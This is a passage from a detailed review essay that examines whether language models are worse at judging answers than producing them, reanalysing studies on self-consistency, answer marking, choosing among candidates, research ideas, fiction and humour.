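| A right answer with sound reasoning | 83% | 0.66 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 79% | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 90% | 0.79 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 |
| A valid example of the concept | 94% | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 83% | 0.67 |
| An example and a list of attributes it has | 89% | 0.78 |
| An example and a list including an attribute it lacks | 96% | 0.91 |
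| A list of valid examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | 89% | 0.77 |

The models nearly always accepted a single example they had written, but they accepted their own lists less often, where one doubtful item is enough for a "no". Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 71% of its own lists of examples, and GPT-5.2 accepted 77%. Models sometimes differed greatly. After writing a right answer with deliberately wrong reasoning, GPT-4o always recognised it as such, while GPT-5 did so 47% of the time. Random variation accounts for little of this. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 instances five times each, on average 92% of the runs gave the most common result for their instance.

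The other two tests use multiple-choice questions. In one, the model rewrites a question so that "None of the above" becomes the right answer, and in the other, so that a different existing option does. It then answers its own version. In the medical part of the study, corrected agreement on these tests averaged 0.47 and 0.61.

GPT-4o was the least consistent of the nine models in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study it was close to perfect on several tests involving examples and attributes. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, and the 2026 study left out multiple-choice questions that the model had initially answered wrongly. A model's consistency score on one test may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do on another.

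The yes-or-no tests also bring back the problem that Li and colleagues had avoided by design. "Yes" always counts as agreement, even when the model was told to write something wrong, because it is then asked whether the text is wrong. A model that answered yes to everything would therefore score a perfect 1 on all ten tests, and the correction for guessing doesn't prevent this. The models don't behave that way on every test, since they said yes to only 46% of the questions about incomplete reasoning. But some may lean towards yes more than others, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

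### Finding the mistake behind a contradiction

A contradiction shows that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model failed when writing or when judging. In the "None of the above" test, Mancoridis and Hitzig's prompt gives the example of "What is 3 + 5?", with 8, 9, 10 and 11 as options. A good revision is "What is 3 + 15?", with "None of the above" added, because 18 is not among the options. Suppose that a model instead writes "What is 3 + 6?" and leaves 9 on the list. The test counts the model as consistent whenever it picks "None of the above", which gives four possible cases:

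| Question the model writes | Option it picks | Test result | Where the mistake is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 3 + 15? | None of the above | Consistent | There is none |
| What is 3 + 15? | 8 | Inconsistent | In solving |
| What is 3 + 6? | 9 | Inconsistent | In writing |
| What is 3 + 6? | None of the above | Consistent | In both |

A model that writes the faulty question and then picks 9 has solved the problem correctly, but it gets the same result as a model that calculates 3 + 15 as 8. Counting such cases as failures of evaluation would make a model look bad at evaluating when its error was in writing the question.

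In published examples, the mistake can be in either the answer or the model's later judgment of it. In one of Li and colleagues' illustrations, the task is to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that the total is 52. The model's answer is 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which equals 61, and its later judgment that this does not equal 52 is correct. When ChatGPT was given 7 + 8, its answer was right but its judgment of that answer was wrong.

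Mancoridis and colleagues give a less obvious example from Claude Sonnet 4. The model wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two are third cousins, then rejected this answer when grading it. The brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, so the two share great-great-grandparents, which makes them third cousins.

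Mancoridis and colleagues used an automatic procedure to estimate a minimum potemkin rate. When a model had answered an MMLU question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and produced a subtly wrong version of each answer. It then graded the answers. About 31% of the grades differed from what the instructions implied, and they doubled this to report a rate of 0.62. They argue that this is a lower bound because a model that rejects its own answer has misunderstood something, either when answering or when grading, while a wrong answer that it approves goes unnoticed. This argument supports the 31% better than the doubled figure. The procedure also doesn't separate errors in writing from errors in grading, so the result can't show that the models were worse at one than the other.

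Reading the text closely doesn't always show whether a model failed to follow the instructions or misjudged its own output. To test judgments of incomplete reasoning, Mancoridis and Hitzig asked GPT-5 to diagnose a 13-year-old girl's knee pain and leave a gap in its explanation. It named the right disorder and listed her age, her sports injury and several symptoms, but left out the finding from her scan. It then judged the explanation complete. They describe this as a failure to notice the gap, but GPT-5 may instead have written a more complete explanation than it was asked for. The same uncertainty applies to the average of −0.08 on this test.

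### Agreement without accuracy

A model can also agree with itself and be wrong both times, as when it writes "What is 3 + 6?" with 9 as an option and then picks "None of the above". Because of this danger, Li and colleagues checked whether their training had also made Alpaca more accurate. After three rounds, the average score across the six tasks had risen from about 64% to 74% for generating and from about 80% to 88% for judging. They suggest that an answer is more likely to be right when the model's judgment supports it, so discarding the contradictory pairs leaves better training data. On trivia questions, the consistent answers matched the answer key more often than the inconsistent ones.

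But a model can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. One of the six tasks was the arithmetic puzzle about changing a single number to reach a new total. Between the first and third rounds of training, consistency on this task rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, while the share of correct answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%.

The potemkin study also shows that a more self-consistent model can be less accurate. Qwen2-VL contradicted itself on about 7% of its own examples but had the highest error rate in the generation task, 62%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on about 31% and had the lowest error rate, 23%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the generation task had constraints that the incoherence test lacked.

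Repeating a question doesn't solve the problem either. Tan, Sun and colleagues, in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. They found that errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, but these repeated errors do not. Checking for disagreement among the answers will miss them.

Mancoridis and Hitzig looked for a link between consistency and real-world mistakes in medicine. They used 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that AI models had made in medical conversations. In one, a patient with heart disease reports tightness in the chest and asks whether it is anxiety. The model's answer was that the symptoms fit anxiety and that the patient should seek emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared. It should have given urgent safety instructions immediately. The dataset records which of these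 mistakes each model repeats in newly generated versions of the scenarios. Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts and measured each model's consistency on the same concepts.

More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after controlling for their accuracy on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.1 in corrected agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the "consistency dilemma", because developers want models that apply a concept the same way when they write and when they check.

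The evidence for the dilemma is fairly weak. The relationship holds between models but not within them, so knowing that a model is more consistent about seizures than about asthma doesn't help predict where it will make more mistakes. The result therefore depends on a comparison of ten models at most, which differ in many other ways. Without the test of incomplete reasoning, the estimated effect falls by almost half and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same model.

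That dependence is hard to interpret. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that many of the medical mistakes are omissions, such as a missing safety warning, and that the test also concerns omissions. But a model scores well on the test by recognising that its reasoning is incomplete, which should help it avoid such mistakes. A tendency to say yes might explain the result better, because it would raise a model's consistency score and might also make the model more willing to accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is only anxiety. No one appears to have tested this.

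## Marking answers and choosing among them

A model scored against an answer key gets no credit for making the same mistake twice. Researchers have used answer keys to test two kinds of judging: marking, in which a model decides whether a single answer is right, and choosing, in which it picks the best of several answers to the same question. The studies below can't test the claim that compares models with humans, because none of them tested people on both solving and judging.

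### Marking trivia answers

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared solving with marking on 905 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM-2 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, answered the questions, and the researchers marked the answers by hand. All the models except Vicuna-13B then wrote their own marking guides and marked the answers with one of four labels: "correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" or "I don't know". When a model chose "partially correct", the researchers asked it to choose between correct and incorrect. They left "I don't know" out of the accuracy figures.

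GPT-4 solved 88% of the questions and marked other models' answers with 80% accuracy. GPT-3.5 solved 79% and marked with 62% accuracy, and PaLM-2 solved 66% and marked with 70% accuracy. Taken at face value, these figures show a reversed gap for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 but not for PaLM-2.

But PaLM-2 marked answers from three models that were right 71% of the time on average, so it would have done slightly better by approving every answer. About 64% of the answers GPT-4 marked were right, and it did about 16 points better than it would have by approving them all.

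Oh and colleagues also published counts of right and wrong verdicts, for the questions that the marking model had itself solved. The percentages below are recalculated from those counts:

| Marking model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.5% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 31.6% | 76.5% | 58.6% | 0.86 |
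| PaLM-2 | 90.6% | 16.3% | 78.5% | 53.5% | 0.88 |

The three models have almost the same plain accuracy, but GPT-4 has by far the highest balanced accuracy, and PaLM-2's is close to chance. The F1 score, which the paper reports, reverses the balanced accuracy ranking. It combines the share of right answers that the model accepts with the share of accepted answers that are right, and gives no credit for rejecting a wrong answer, so it favors lenient models when most answers are right. PaLM-2 would have scored 0.91 by accepting every answer it marked.

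The counts for PaLM-2 are inconsistent. Three models' answers to the questions it solved should give about 1,790 verdicts at most, but its row adds up to 1,913. Even if all the surplus were wrong answers that it accepted, its rejection rate would still be only about 27%.

The headline comparison is therefore misleading. GPT-4 was the only useful marker of the three models, even though it appears to have a reversed gap. PaLM-2, the only model without a reversed gap, could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. A model's marking score, unlike its solving score, depends on whose answers it is marking.

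GPT-4's 8-point gap also depends on including Vicuna's answers. GPT-4 marked GPT-3.5's answers with 88% accuracy and PaLM-2's with 87%, about the same as GPT-4's own solving score, but Vicuna's with only 64%. Vicuna's output was often strange. Asked which actor won an Oscar for *The Philadelphia Story*, it listed four actors, including the right one, and then repeated the question. GPT-4 marked this answer "incorrect" but marked a similar list of film directors "I don't know".

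Some of GPT-4's errors may come from applying a stricter standard than the human markers did. They accepted "painting" as Jan van Eyck's field when the answer key had "oil painting", and they accepted right answers followed by irrelevant text. GPT-4's own marking guide counted missing or irrelevant details as reasons to mark an answer only partially correct. The prompt also asked for only a verdict, so the models could not work out the answer first.

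GPT-4 accepted 118 of 578 wrong answers to questions it had solved, which a different standard doesn't explain. It also didn't approve 7.7% of its own right answers. So when marking, it sometimes failed to use knowledge it had shown when answering, though its overall scores don't establish that it marked worse than it solved.

### How newer models mark mathematics

Newer models give better evidence, because some of them have marked their own solutions to difficult problems. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to recent olympiad problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 58% of them right. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier mistake.

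When each model marked its own solutions, the share of steps it judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly, except on a few problems. Leniency can't explain this, because approving every step would only have matched the writing score. To beat that score, a model must catch more bad steps than the number of good steps it wrongly flags. The rule about earlier mistakes makes marking easier, because a model that finds the first mistake can reject everything that depends on it. Even so, the result goes against the own-score claim for these three models.

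Leniency was still common among the weaker of the 29 models that marked these solutions. Balanced accuracy on individual steps, which is the average of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, was 86.5% for GPT-5, 83.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the two shares, so both can be calculated. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more than 97% of right steps but rejected only about 44% of wrong ones. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of right steps and rejected 14% of wrong ones, so it was about as lenient as PaLM-2 had been with trivia.

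The wording of the prompt can change a marker's score more than the choice of model does. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models marked AI-written olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the weakest model to 87.7% for the strongest. One prompt, which demanded strict step-by-step checking, lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27 points because it made models more likely to reject correct proofs.

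Naik and colleagues also found that a model's skill at writing proofs can make it worse at marking them. In one example, a proof lacked a necessary argument, and the model marking it supplied the argument itself and passed the proof. To make use of this tendency, they wrote a prompt that asks the model to repair the proof first, and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With a set of 12 such specialised prompts, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, identified 137 of 140 reasoning errors at least once. No single prompt found nearly as many (the strictest found 108), and some rejected over a third of correct proofs.

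A model can understand what is wrong with a solution and still misjudge how many marks to deduct. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares AI judges with experts on solutions written by people, and describes cases in which the judge identified the student's key error but gave too many marks.

Models can also be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid work but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid work. Even the top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, was better at rejecting invalid work than accepting valid work. Writing a checking program is itself a generation task, so these errors may come from how the models wrote the programs as well as from what they took to be valid.

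### Choosing among several answers

Choosing avoids the question of leniency, because the model must pick one answer. In the comparison described earlier, between a model's choice among its own answers and a random pick, Jiang and colleagues call the difference DG-DIFF, for discrimination and generation:

DG-DIFF = score of the chosen answer − score of an answer picked at random

A positive DG-DIFF means that choosing helped, and a negative one is a reversed gap.

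They tested 14 models on four tasks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and open-ended instructions (MT-Bench), where GPT-4 scored the responses out of 10. For each result they tested the null hypothesis that choosing is no better than generating (DG-DIFF is zero or less). They report that 54 of 56 tests failed to reject it, but their table has 55 results, because they left GPT-4 Turbo out of MT-Bench so that GPT-4 would not score itself. Choosing was significantly better in two results, both on trivia, with gains of 3.2 points for Llama 2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5.

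A test like this checks whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that choosing doesn't help. When they aren't, choosing may be worse, equally good, or better by too little to detect. Establishing a reversed gap, where choosing is worse, would require rejecting the assumption that choosing is at least as good. Choosing scored higher in 28 of the 55 results, lower in 25 and the same in 2.

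The statistical tests may also have been weaker than the size of the datasets suggests. For Llama 2 13B, choosing raised the trivia score by 1.4 points, and the paper reports a 7% probability of a gain that large arising by luck. The paper lists 17,944 trivia questions, so 1.4 points would be about 250 extra right answers. For a gain of that size, the paper's test would give a probability below 4%, however many answers had changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The paper probably used a smaller sample for the test, which would make gains of a point or two hard to detect.

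A few of the results probably show a reversed gap. On GSM8K, the chat versions of Llama 2 13B and 70B scored 5.5 and 5.9 points lower when choosing, differences too large to be due to chance on 1,319 problems. The largest drop, described earlier, was Llama 2 7B's fall from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia. Without that result, the average on the trivia task would be +0.2 instead of about −1.0.

That drop is partly due to the answer format. Llama 2 7B didn't name any of the options in about 26% of its replies, and Jiang and colleagues scored these as if it had picked the worst answer available. If those questions were no easier than the rest, scoring the replies as random picks would recover at most 10 of the 17 points. Asking the model to write out its chosen answer instead of giving a number raised its score to 29.3%, still well below 37.1%.

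### How little a perfect chooser can gain

Choosing can only change the score on questions where some of the candidates are right and others wrong. Suppose a model writes four answers to each of 1,000 questions, with these results:

| Questions | Candidate answers | Right after a random pick | Right after a perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | All right | 850 | 850 |
| 100 | All wrong | 0 | 0 |
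| 50 | Two right, two wrong | 25 | 50 |
| 1,000 | | 875 (87.5%) | 900 (90%) |

Even perfect judgment gives a DG-DIFF of only 2.5 points. A model that chose well on 40 of the 50 mixed questions, the ones that gave it a real choice, would score 89%. Its DG-DIFF would still be only 1.5, so it would look barely better at choosing than at generating.

GPT-4 Turbo was close to such a ceiling on GSM8K. A random pick from its answers was right 93.6% of the time, so choosing could add at most 6.4 points, and only if every question it could get wrong also had a right candidate. It added 0.7. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the candidates were mixed, so 0.7 could be most of the available gain or very little of it. A better measure divides DG-DIFF by the gain that a perfect chooser would make:

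Share of possible gain = (chosen − random) / (best available − random)

In the example above, this is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

DG-DIFF also depends on how plausible the wrong candidates are. A further experiment replaced wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided wrong GSM8K answers by 100. DG-DIFF rose on both tasks, and on trivia the models were much better at choosing answers than at generating them. The models could therefore handle the format when the alternatives were obviously wrong. Their own mistakes are harder to reject, presumably because a model tends to generate wrong answers that it would also rate as plausible. These mistakes work much like the hard negatives that West and colleagues built deliberately.

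### The FLAN models

Two older models did noticeably better at choosing. Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA, and Flan-UL2 gained 4.2 and 4.8. Jiang and colleagues call these models "non-autoregressive" and suggest that the reversed gap may be related to autoregressive pre-training, the usual training to predict the next token.

The label is wrong if it describes how the models produce text. Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 both have an encoder, which reads the whole input at once, and an autoregressive decoder, which writes the output token by token as other language models do. Their pre-training task is different. Flan-T5 learned to restore missing stretches of text from the text on both sides, and Flan-UL2 learned from a mixture of such tasks.

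The pre-training task may still matter, but two models aren't enough to isolate its effect. Jiang and colleagues caution that the training data may also differ, and the FLAN models have an encoder. Both also went through instruction training, which commonly includes many classification tasks, and these resemble choosing among answers. On mathematics, where Flan-T5 started at 13.3% and Flan-UL2 at 21.6%, they gained only about a point or less, similar to several ordinary models.

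### Choosing when more is at stake

More recent experiments leave more room for improvement. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempt each of 189 computer tasks 32 times by typing commands. The tasks came from two benchmarks, OpenThoughts-TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, and included configuring systems and repairing software. Models then scored each attempt separately, and the highest-scoring one counted as their choice. These are the percentages of tasks on which the chosen attempt worked:

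| Who chose the attempt | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random pick) | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5.2, a much stronger open model | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| A perfect chooser | 85.0% | 56.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B gained 12 to 14 points by choosing among its own attempts, so it had no reversed gap. But this was only 28% of the possible gain on the first benchmark and 41% on the second, while GLM-5.2, choosing among the same attempts, achieved 53% and 65%. On one task where only one of Qwen's 32 attempts had worked, Qwen scored 31 of them as successes and chose no better than chance, while GLM-5.2 picked the one that worked.

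*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) suggests that one reason ordinary AI judges fail to pick good attempts is that they often give several attempts the same score. In these computer tasks, the record of each attempt also includes error messages and test results, which can help the judge. A model judging trivia answers doesn't have this information, so results from the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable.

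A random pick is also an easy standard to beat when answers are short, because a model can improve on it by taking its most common answer, without judging anything. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, used this majority vote as the baseline. They drew four answers to each problem from small open models and used a judge only when the answers differed. On three sets of mathematics and science problems, the models judging their own answers scored 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points below the majority vote. A stronger model given the same prompt scored 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points above it.

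The models' losses don't amount to a reversed gap, because the vote pools four answers and is usually more accurate than a single one. Agrawal and colleagues give a condition for when a judge's approval of a minority answer should overrule the vote. For any answer, divide the probability that it is right by the probability that it is wrong to get its odds. A verdict carries enough evidence if

(probability of the verdict if the answer is right) / (probability of the verdict if it is wrong) > (odds of the majority answer) / (odds of the minority answer)

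Suppose the majority answer has an 80% chance of being right and the minority answer 20%. Their odds of being right are 4 and 0.25, so for a model's approval of the minority answer to overturn the vote, approval would have to be at least 16 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. On the trivia counts above, it was 3.8 times as likely for GPT-4 and only 1.1 times for PaLM-2. GPT-4's verdicts were informative, but its approval alone shouldn't have overturned such a vote. A model can therefore judge single answers fairly well and still lower accuracy when it overrules a majority.

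### What a second look adds

Another way to use a judge is to have a model keep answering until the judge accepts one of its answers. If this can go on long enough, accuracy ends up equal to the share of accepted answers that are right. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure a judge's value as

Verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

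The trivia markers also differ clearly on this measure. Keeping only the answers that GPT-4 accepted would have raised the share of correct answers from 74% to 92%. For PaLM-2, the share would have risen from 83.6% to 84.7%.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. Models that solved more problems also marked answers more accurately, but they gained little from marking their own answers, and no more than weaker models did. Judges helped most when they came from a different model family than the solver. They accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the ones they were marking.

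A model that judges well can still gain little from marking its own answers if it already checks its work while generating them. This checking uses some of the model's ability to judge, so the benefit is included in its "generating" score, and a separate round of marking has fewer catchable mistakes to find. Models in the Qwen3 family used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with only 1% to 2% for those in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

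Judges helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is quick to check even if it was hard to fill in, but checking an answer about who directed a film takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Marking therefore has little natural advantage over answering in trivia, the only task in the study by Oh and colleagues.

### Failing to solve and failing to judge

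The trivia counts show little sign that models judge worse on questions they can't answer, at least when the answer being judged is right. They should judge worse on those questions if judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one. GPT-4 accepted 79% of right answers to questions it had solved and 78% to questions it had got wrong. The figures for PaLM-2 were 91% and 89%. GPT-3.5 had a wider gap, with 86% and 73%.

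Oh and colleagues treat it as paradoxical for a model to accept a right answer to a question that it got wrong. But people often do this, as when they recognise a name they couldn't recall. PaLM-2 may not have recognised the right answers at all, since it also accepted most wrong ones. The paper doesn't report how often the models rejected wrong answers to the questions they had failed, so we can't distinguish recognition from leniency.

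*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives more direct evidence of a link. The researchers planted four kinds of error in responses to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. For example, they changed a database command that deletes inactive users so that it deletes all users. Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty response twice, once with feedback explaining the fix and once without. The researchers selected 574 cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, so they knew which revision was better.

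Gemini 3 Flash judged these pairs after trying to repair the same faulty responses itself. It preferred the fixed version 87.7% of the time when it had repaired the response without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. It was worse at judging errors it couldn't repair alone, but it still judged most of them correctly. This fits the weak link Lin and colleagues found between answering a question and judging another model's answer to it.

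The 15.5-point difference doesn't prove that failing to repair an error causes the failure to judge it, because some errors are subtle enough to be hard for any model both to fix and to notice. The answer key also came from a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which decided whether each revision had fixed the error. However, it had the correct fix, and its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

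The judges did much worse on the 205 cases where Gemini 3 Flash wrote both revisions and fixed the error only when it had feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed version 54.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 54.4%, with ties allowed. But when Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed the judge each original response next to its faulty copy, it preferred the original 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the kind of error. Even if all its failures had involved these 205 errors, it would have judged at least three-quarters of them correctly.

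The judge could therefore detect most of these errors when the two texts differed in little else. The revisions also differed in tone, length and formatting, and those written without feedback had a higher proportion of stylistic changes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favours such changes over substantive corrections. If so, some of its failures came from giving too little weight to errors it could detect.

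## Research ideas and creative writing

There is no answer key for a research proposal or a short story. To test how well a model judges such work, researchers compare its verdicts with people's, preferably experts'. But experts also disagree with each other, which limits how high any judge can score. Suppose two reviewers sort ideas into strong and weak, and each independently reaches the right verdict with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

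Agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Suppose two equally accurate reviewers and a model each choose between two options, and their errors are independent. If the reviewers agree with each other 56% of the time, each is right about 67% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with each reviewer only 67% of the time, and a model that agreed with them 56% of the time would be judging as well as they do. A model's agreement with experts therefore means little unless we know how often two experts agree.

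### Research ideas on paper

Agreement was about as low in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared ideas from people and from a model. The study paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. For each of the same topics, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them by comparing pairs in a tournament. A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who had written which.

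The reviewers gave Claude's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference in overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, was not statistically significant. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

Si and colleagues tested whether judges could tell ideas with review scores in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. When they split the human reviewers in half, one half agreed with the other 56.1% of the time. The best of five model judges, which used Claude, agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, and the other four ranged from 43.3% to 51.7%. Si and colleagues conclude that models can't yet evaluate ideas reliably.

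That conclusion is fair, but the test is weak evidence that models are worse than people at judging ideas. All five model scores are consistent with a test of 60 ideas, and if that was its size, the best model was less than two ideas behind the reviewers. Models and people also both did much better with finished papers. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, and the agreement between human reviewers on papers from the same conference was 71.9%. These two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that ideas are hard for anyone to judge before someone has tried them.

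Better evidence comes from comparing how Si and Claude chose from the same pool. Si picked 49 of Claude's ideas by hand, and Claude had chosen only 17 of them. Reviewers gave Si's picks an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for Claude's. A reversed gap would look like this, with the model producing good ideas but overlooking some of the best ones. However, the difference is only about twice its standard error, and it depends on the taste of one person, who had also helped design the study.

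### Carrying the ideas out

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn ideas from the first study into finished projects. Each was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

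| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

Scores for Claude's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, which erased Claude's advantage and left its ideas behind on each. That final deficit is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. Luck may also explain part of the fall, because unusually high scores tend to drop when measured again, and the 24 AI ideas in this study started with an average overall score of 5.38, compared with 4.83 for all of Claude's top-ranked ideas. However, their average then fell well below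 4.83.

The follow-up also gives reason to doubt the reviewers' scores that the first study used as its standard for judging. Reviewers' scores for an idea only weakly predicted the scores for the finished project, and for AI ideas, the two sets of excitement scores had a moderately negative correlation. A model that disagreed with those reviewers may therefore have been right in some cases. The two studies show neither a lasting advantage in generating nor a clear deficit in judging, so they don't establish that the model generates ideas better than it judges them. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old.

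### Stories

Early models wrote and judged fiction poorly. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked ten experts, including creative writing teachers and literary agents, to apply 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. One test was whether a story has meaning below the surface. Twelve stories from *The New Yorker* passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 passed between 9% and 30%.

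The same three models then applied the tests themselves. The experts' agreement with each other averaged 0.41 on kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' kappa with the experts' majority verdict averaged between −0.01 and 0.04, so here they fell clearly short of the human standard. But they also wrote far worse than the professionals, so this isn't a case of models generating better than they evaluate.

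Trained writers and general readers disagree about how well newer models write. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models and graduates of leading writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models worked from a prompt, 28 readers with the same training as the graduates preferred the AI passage for its quality about 27% of the time, while 516 other college-educated readers preferred it about 57% of the time.

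The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on each author's complete works. After this training, the trained readers chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers chose it 70% of the time. This satisfies the generating half of the human-comparison claim, at least for short imitations, because the model wrote as well as trained writers or better. The study didn't test the models as judges. The choice of human standard matters for such a test, because a model can't agree closely with a group whose members hardly agree with each other. On the quality of the prompted passages, the trained readers' kappa was 0.41 and the general readers' was 0.08.

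In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) come closest to finding a reversed gap in fiction. They collected 100 stories by people from an online writing forum and 100 by five language models, and had people and a model judge rate them from 1 to 5. People rated the two sets similarly for creativity, giving the human stories 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27. The model judge gave the human stories 4.90 and every AI story a 5.

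The judge gave every AI story full marks, so its scores can't be used to rank them. It did little better with the human stories, where its ratings had a correlation with people's of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. So models wrote about as well as the forum's writers, while a model judged the results quite differently from human readers. This fits the human-comparison claim, but the human raters were not the writers, and disagreement among the raters may explain some of the low correlation. Asking the judge to compare two stories might also have revealed more than asking for scores, since it gave nearly all of them the top mark.

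### Jokes

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same three models as joke writers and as judges. It used oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give a funny answer to a prompt. One prompt was to tear up a coupon and say one line. A winning human answer was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" GPT-4.1 answered, "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?"

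Japanese speakers rated the answers from 0 to 4 for funniness. For each of 200 prompts, the researchers included the human answers with the most, an average number of, and the fewest votes on the original website. They also added a popular answer to a different prompt. These are the average ratings from people and from GPT-4.1:

| Answer | Rated by people | Rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 |
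| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Answer to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 |

The models wrote better jokes than the least popular human players but worse ones than the average players. When the models judged jokes, their ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27. GPT-4.1 gave lower relevance ratings to answers that belonged to a different prompt, but it still rated them almost as funny as the best human answers.

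The models were weak writers compared with good human players. People who write jokes only as well as the models would probably still recognise that an answer to the wrong prompt isn't funny, which would make this a reversed gap. But Sakabe and colleagues didn't have the same people write and judge.

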